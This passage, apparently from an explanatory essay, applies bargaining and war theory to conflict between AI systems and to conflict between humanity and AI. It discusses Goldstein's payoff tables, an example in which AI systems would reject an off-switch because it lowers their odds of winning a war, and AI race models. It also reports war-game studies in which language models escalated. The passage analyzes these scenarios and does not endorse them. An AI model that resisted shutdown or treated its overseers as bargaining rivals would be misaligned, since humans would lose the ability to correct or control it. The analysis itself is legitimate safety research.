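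Two sides can still miscoordinate even when both are excellent at proof and commitment, because each may have to choose its commitments before it knows the other's, like the two players who submitted different programs. One remedy is a commitment with a fallback. If the first demands are incompatible, both sides turn to a second procedure, and then to a third if necessary. Another is a *surrogate goal*. A designer gives an AI system an extra aim, such as preventing someone from simulating clouds, and makes it respond to threats against that aim exactly as it would to threats against what its owner really values. If an opponent threatens the surrogate goal instead, carrying out the threat does little damage. This works only if the opponent believes the system has the surrogate goal, which again requires some way to verify aims.

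Spite makes bargaining harder by reducing what a side thinks it loses from war. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a stake of 100 in a war, and each loses 10 by fighting. Without spite, A would accept any share above 40. If A dislikes each point B gets half as much as it likes a point of its own, it will refuse anything below about 46.7. If both sides care as much about the other's loss as about their own gain, the game is zero-sum and no settlement is better than war for both. Clifton thinks such extreme spite is unlikely, but he warns that training could favour milder forms if developers select systems for how well they do relative to their opponents, because harming an opponent then improves a system's position.

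Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves to be transparent. If building a transparent successor takes a long time, a system that tries may fall dangerously far behind its rivals. Partial progress could also make things worse. Clifton points out that if commitments become more credible but remain imperfect, systems may more often commit to carrying out threats.

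### Deals that growing power undoes

The fifth step assumes that both sides will keep the settlement. Goldstein doubts this because he expects AI systems to become much stronger. He argues that more data and computing power improve performance predictably, that some abilities appear suddenly as systems grow, and that AI systems may speed up their own development. Like the declining state in Powell's model, a government that expected a large leap in AI capabilities might attack first, or the AI systems might expect that attack and strike before it came.

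Goldstein's first reason is weaker than the other two. He cites a later paper by Fearon arguing that rational rivals can often reach a bargain when power shifts gradually. Steady, predictable improvement might therefore be manageable. The danger comes from sudden jumps, and it is hard to predict how common or how large they would be.

Some deals would themselves shift power, such as one in which humans might want AI systems to accept an off-switch. Suppose the systems would have a 30% chance of winning a war without the switch and a 5% chance with it. Even if humans offered them 30% of the stake in return, the systems could expect to defend only about 5% once the switch was in place. Humans would face the same problem in reverse if they let AI systems improve themselves. Proof of present strength does not help with either deal, because the problem is what each side will be able to do later.

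Goldstein also asks what would keep such a war limited. His payoffs are as follows, with humanity's first.

| | AI systems fight a limited war | AI systems fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity fights a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Humanity fights a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Restraint is worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Schelling argued that human enemies can coordinate on conspicuous limits, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. Goldstein worries that AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's. Data centres may also be inside human cities. These differences are real, but language models learn from human writing and may recognize the same limits. This part of the argument explains why a war might escalate rather than why it would start.

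Goldstein's proposals include better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, trade between humans and AI systems, and even territory for an AI state. Better measurement would remove one reason for war, disagreement about the present odds of winning. But it could also work against his purpose by showing humans that the systems were about to overtake them, which would give humans another reason to fight.

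Delaney applies the same reasoning to states racing to build superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Satellites can reveal weapons and the size of data centres, but a rival's algorithms are much harder to identify from a distance, especially if developers keep their best models to themselves. Spies could provide some of this information. Delaney considers commitment the more serious problem. He thinks a state that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. No treaty could then restrain it, so its rivals might have a rational reason to go to war before it succeeded.

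Two of Delaney's possible remedies depend on AI. Much better lie detectors could show whether leaders meant to keep their promises, but not what their successors would do. A superintelligent system could refuse to help its own country dominate others, but this would reassure rivals only if they could verify the system's aims, which again raises the problem of interpreting a neural network.

### Races in which knowledge adds danger

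*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes a race in which knowledge can do harm, whereas the discussion so far has treated it mostly as a possible remedy for the dangers of secrecy. In this race, several teams try to be the first to build a powerful AI system, and each can go faster by neglecting safety.

In the two-team version, each team's capability is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the higher value of capability minus s wins the race. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. The number e measures the enmity between the teams.

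Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by Δ. The other can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to

s = Δ/e

without giving its rival a reason to overtake, or full safety if this comes to more than 1. A leader with a large lead can be careful, but one with a small lead has to take risks.

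If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e) in the cases below. These choices give the following chances of disaster.

| Range of capability, μ | Enmity, e | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
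| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In all three rows, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. But real developers have a fair idea of their own progress, so the last two columns are a better guide to the effect of disclosure. Disclosure changes nothing in the first row, makes a disaster more likely in the second, and makes one less likely in the third.

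Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examine the question for rival states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Here again, knowing a competitor's progress can add to the danger under some conditions. In the two-team model, this knowledge does harm only if the winner takes everything, safety slows a team down, and the gap between the teams is small. A team that learned its rival was far behind could be more careful. If both teams could bind themselves to a safety standard, they would have no reason to give up safety when the race was close.

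### How much of this anyone has observed

The evidence on mutual inspection is still mostly mathematical. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that many results on new forms of commitment and transparency between AI systems were "still very much theoretical in nature", and they called for practical ways to apply them.

Experiments have covered bargaining and conflict without such tools. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 study by Mike Lewis and colleagues in which AI agents negotiated with people, and neither side knew how much the other valued the goods. An agent trained by trial and error reached agreement less often than one trained to imitate people. The study is a direct example of bargaining with hidden aims, but its agents were very simple by today's standards.

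In war games by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues summarize, language models played the leaders of eight imaginary nations. All five models tested escalated to some degree, even from neutral starting conditions. In Payne's more recent nuclear crisis games, the models had no way to prove anything to each other, so the games do not test what verified disclosure could achieve.

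Hammond and colleagues describe research on German petrol stations that began to use pricing algorithms around 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to avoid one kind of conflict, price wars, at drivers' expense. But petrol stations post their prices on signs and can respond to each other many times a day, so they can quickly detect and punish a price cut. An AI system deciding whether to attack a rival with hidden strength might get only one chance and would have no comparable public information about that strength.
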